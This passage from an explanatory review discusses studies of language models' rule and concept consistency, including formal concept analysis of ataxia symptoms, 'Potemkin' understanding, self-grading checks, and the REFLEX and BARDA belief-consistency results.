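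*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) used attribute exploration itself and gave the model texts to consult, so it tested the model's ability to extract information from those texts more than its recall. The objects were 122 rare diseases that cause ataxia (poor coordination), and the attributes were 160 symptoms. For each proposed rule, a search program retrieved passages from short descriptions of the diseases, and a small language model used them to look for a counterexample. The rule was accepted if the model found none among up to ten candidate diseases.

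The exploration started from 10 or 20 symptoms and added others over 20 rounds. Yang and Lee then compared the accepted rules with expert records of each disease's symptoms. They counted a rule as correct if every disease with the symptoms in its condition also had those in its conclusion. They could check only rules whose symptoms all appeared in the records. Each cell gives the result for 10 starting symptoms first, then for 20.

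| Model | Rules accepted | Rules checked | Correct | Reference rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 99 / 172 | 22 / 57 | 23% / 42% | 21% / 31% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 298 / 404 | 43 / 98 | 16% / 15% | 44% / 73% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 263 / 544 | 11 / 67 | 27% / 57% | 34% / 32% |

Across the three models, about a fifth of the checked rules were correct with 10 starting symptoms and about a third with 20. Some of the percentages are based on very few rules, such as Qwen2.5's 27%, which works out to 3 out of 11. One incorrect rule was that any disease with ataxia and a gait disturbance also causes slurred speech and a particular kind of unsteady walk.

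These models are tiny by current standards, but the texts were also a problem. The descriptions often omit symptoms that the experts recorded, and the system treated missing evidence as a "no". A disease could therefore look like a counterexample just because its description left out a symptom. The system could also miss a real counterexample if the description left out a symptom in the rule's condition.

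Yang and Lee also had GPT-4o-mini judge all 19,520 disease–symptom pairs. Only 22% of the pairs it accepted were right, yet 91% of the rules that followed from its judgments were correct. Vacuous rules may partly explain this, because they count as correct, but Yang and Lee don't report how many there were.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had no texts and had to recall the facts. Their rules had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.41, respectively. The rules from the small models, which had texts and 10 starting symptoms, scored 0.22 to 0.30. Yang and Lee warn against comparing these scores directly, because the explorations without texts stopped early.

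Some problems were visible without the expert records. In the three explorations that started from 20 symptoms, the system logged 294 contradictions, such as a disease in the table that violated an accepted rule. It made only 14 corrections to the table and never withdrew a rule, so the final list could include rules that the table contradicts. Yang and Lee intend the output as a draft for experts, who can start their review with the logged contradictions.

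### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A definition is also a rule, because it separates the cases that belong to a concept from those that don't. Mancoridis and colleagues had models define concepts and tested how well the models used them, with an outside standard for most of the answers. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

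"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a *keystone* as a smallest set of questions that only a person who understands the concept can answer correctly. In the main experiment, the keystone was a request to define the concept. If a model passes the keystone but gets another case wrong, that case is called a *potemkin*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

The table shows the average rates for seven models, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

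| Task | Example | Reported rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | 28% |
| Produce an example | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that 1 stands for guessing. The other two are not doubled.

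Results varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those about psychological biases. When asked to produce examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL gave no acceptable ones from game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes on biases. Each model had only one attempt per concept, so each of these all-or-nothing results is based on at most 11 answers.

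A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticizes *Potemkin Understanding*, objecting mainly that people also memorize definitions they can't apply and that no people took the tests for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the related worry that the tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes that, in their view, someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they selected these examples, so the objection stands. The error rates show that models often misuse concepts they can define, but they don't show that people do so less often.

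Another objection is that one definition isn't enough to establish understanding, even in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this with a simulation in which a model had to define the concept and also judge several examples correctly. They then measured how it did on ten further examples. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly.

The post also criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger and gives halved rates for all three tasks. The halved rate is right for judging examples, but the rates for producing and editing them were never doubled, so the correct figure for both is 40%.

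Disputable labels may also account for some of the errors. The examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the label was the majority verdict of three psychologists. Six of the seven models made more mistakes in judging these examples than in judging those from literature or game theory. The task of producing examples also came with extra demands, such as using no adjectives or making every number in a game different, so a model could fail even if it understood the concept.

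Nearly all of the definitions were correct, so none of this counts against them. Like the models that could explain a grammar rule but not apply it, these models stated rules more reliably than they applied them. A user who finds a contradiction shouldn't assume that the rule is wrong.

### Models that grade themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran two checks that did not use an outside standard, on the same seven models and two more. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether what it had produced was an example. The judgment contradicted the original answer about 11% of the time. The rates were 32% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering.

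In the second check, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had deliberately added a mistake. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Reasoning models had no clear advantage, with rates of 33% for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3.

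Mancoridis and colleagues consider the second rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that approves its own wrong answer escapes detection. But the check can also overcount misunderstanding, because it includes cases where the model fails to put a real mistake into an answer and then correctly approves that answer.

One of their examples shows that we can't tell from a contradiction alone whether a model's answer or its grading is wrong. Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It answered that the two are third cousins, but then rejected this answer when grading it. The brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, which does make the two third cousins, so the mistake was in the grading.

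### Making a model agree with itself

If contradictions reveal mistakes, removing them might make a model more accurate. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Language Models with Rationality*, using a system called REFLEX with an 11-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. For each possible answer, the model gives a reason. For "giraffes give live birth", the reason could be that mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal. The system then asks the model separately whether each statement is true and whether the reason implies the conclusion. It repeats this for the reasons behind those reasons, and also adds the opposite of each statement.

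The result is a *belief graph*, a network of statements and the rules that connect them, with more than 350 nodes per question on average. Kassner and colleagues measure its consistency as

$$1 - \frac{\text{rules whose conditions the model accepts but whose conclusion it rejects}}{\text{rules whose conditions the model accepts}}$$

A solver then removes contradictions by changing answers or discarding rules. It looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, and changing an answer the model gave with high confidence carries a higher penalty than changing one it gave with low confidence.

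| Set of questions | Consistency before / after | Correct answers before / after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% / 96.1% | 79.4% / 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% / 95.9% | 74.0% / 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% / 96.6% | 80.2% / 80.0% |

The system became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. In some cases the solver corrected a mistake. For example, the model had rejected the statement that heating ice leaves a puddle but accepted that heating makes ice melt and that melting ice results in a puddle, so the solver changed the first answer.

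In other cases an over-broad rule made a correct answer wrong. For example, the model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it assigned high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the answer to match.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions the system got wrong. In about 30% of them, it had missed an important rule. For instance, it concluded that a human can't survive losing a lung, because it overlooked that people have two. In another 30% or so, it failed to correct a false belief, and in about 10% it relied on a bad rule, such as inferring that spiders trick their prey because some animals do.

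Even the reason about giraffes contains an overly broad rule, that mammals don't lay eggs, because the platypus is a mammal that does. No question about giraffes would expose this error, because the rule gives the right answer for them.

### When agreement means little

The least accurate model can be the most consistent. *BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) applied the same measure to four OpenAI models, using 3,000 inferences that mixed true and false statements with valid and invalid reasoning.

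| Model | Correct about facts | Correct about inferences | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 74.1% | 63.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 80.6% | 78.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1% | 79.2% | 93.1% |

Curie accepted the inference and all its statements in 2,598 of the 3,000 cases, but this was right in only 1,178. A model that answers "yes" to everything never accepts a rule's conditions while rejecting its conclusion, so it gets a perfect score. To check for this, a user can ask whether mercury is solid and, separately, whether it is liquid.

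Agreement between the rule and the answers also means little if both come from the same source. A model that has never learned that mercury is liquid will omit that exception from its rule and also get the question about mercury wrong. Questions about cases can therefore expose a missing exception only if the model knows about it. Models usually know the exceptions in familiar subjects, as in Allaway and colleagues' test with animals, but they are probably much more often unaware of exceptions involving rare diseases or recent laws.

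To find an exception, someone also has to ask about the right case, and a few random questions will probably miss a rare one. Letting the model choose the cases may not help, since the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game mostly proposed cases that fitted their guess.

It is better to ask a model for a counterexample directly, as it is with human annotators. Attribute exploration does this too. The question "Which metal is not solid at room temperature?" leads directly to mercury if the model has learned about it. But a model pushed to find an exception may give an invalid one, as often happened in *The Counterexample Game*, so the user should still look up the metal's melting point.
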